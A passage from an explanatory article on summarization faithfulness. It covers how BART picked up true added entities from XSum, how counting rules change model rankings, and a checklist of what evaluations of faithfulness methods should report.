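To find out where BART had learned the true details, Cao and colleagues trained one model to fill in missing entities in XSum summaries and another to do so in CNN/DailyMail summaries. Many of the true additions had a high probability under the XSum model and a very low probability under the CNN/DailyMail model. For the entities whose probabilities differed most, they retrieved the ten most similar documents from each dataset. An entity appeared on average 2.19 times in the XSum documents and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail documents.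 Much of the knowledge therefore seems to have come from XSum's training data rather than the general text on which BART was first trained.

Training on unfaithful references teaches a model to add details, but it also teaches some of the facts that make those details true, which complicates the case against such references. But these facts can become outdated. Juncker left office in 2019, and a summarizer that had memorized his title could keep using it. A reader who sees only the summary also cannot tell the 441 true additions from the 421 others.

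#### How the rule changes the results

The choice of what to count as an error can change how models rank. In *FaithBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only harmful hallucinations. When they also counted questionable and harmless additions, it fell to joint seventh. In Ding and colleagues' collection, 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and another 16% were ambiguous or depended on outside knowledge. Counting those as errors too would raise its error rate to about 22%.

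It can also affect which training method looks best. Cao and colleagues trained BART with a penalty for entities that their classifier labeled false, but not for true additions. With the milder of two penalties, the share of entities missing from the source fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, while the share of new two-word sequences rose slightly, from 74.5% to 74.9%. Loss truncation, with 30% of the data dropped, lowered these shares to 41.3% and 73.4%. The penalty thus removed more outside entities than loss truncation did, without making the model copy more. Many true additions remained, however, and a strict test would count them as errors.

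In the same experiment, the size of the measured gain depended on the scorer. The share of factual entities rose from 82.8% to 90.1% when measured with the classifier that had supplied the training penalty. The faithfulness score from Goyal and Durrett's classifier, which was not used in training, rose only from 34.6 to 37.3.

### What an evaluation needs to report

A claim that a training method improves faithfulness is credible if the evaluation provides the following:

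- The amount of copying for both the new system and the ordinary one, with a comparison at equal levels. Researchers can train controls as Ladhak and colleagues did, or adjust one model's copying as it writes.
- The number of claims per summary, the share of claims that are unsupported, and the share of the source's important facts that the summary keeps.
- A faithfulness score from a detector that had no role in filtering the data, supplying the reward or choosing the outputs.
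- Human judgements of individual claims for a sample of each system's summaries. These can also reveal whether the detector treats the two systems differently.
- Separate counts of contradictions, false additions and true additions, so that readers can apply either rule.
- A margin of error. If people judge 100 summaries and find half of them faithful, the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the reported gains.
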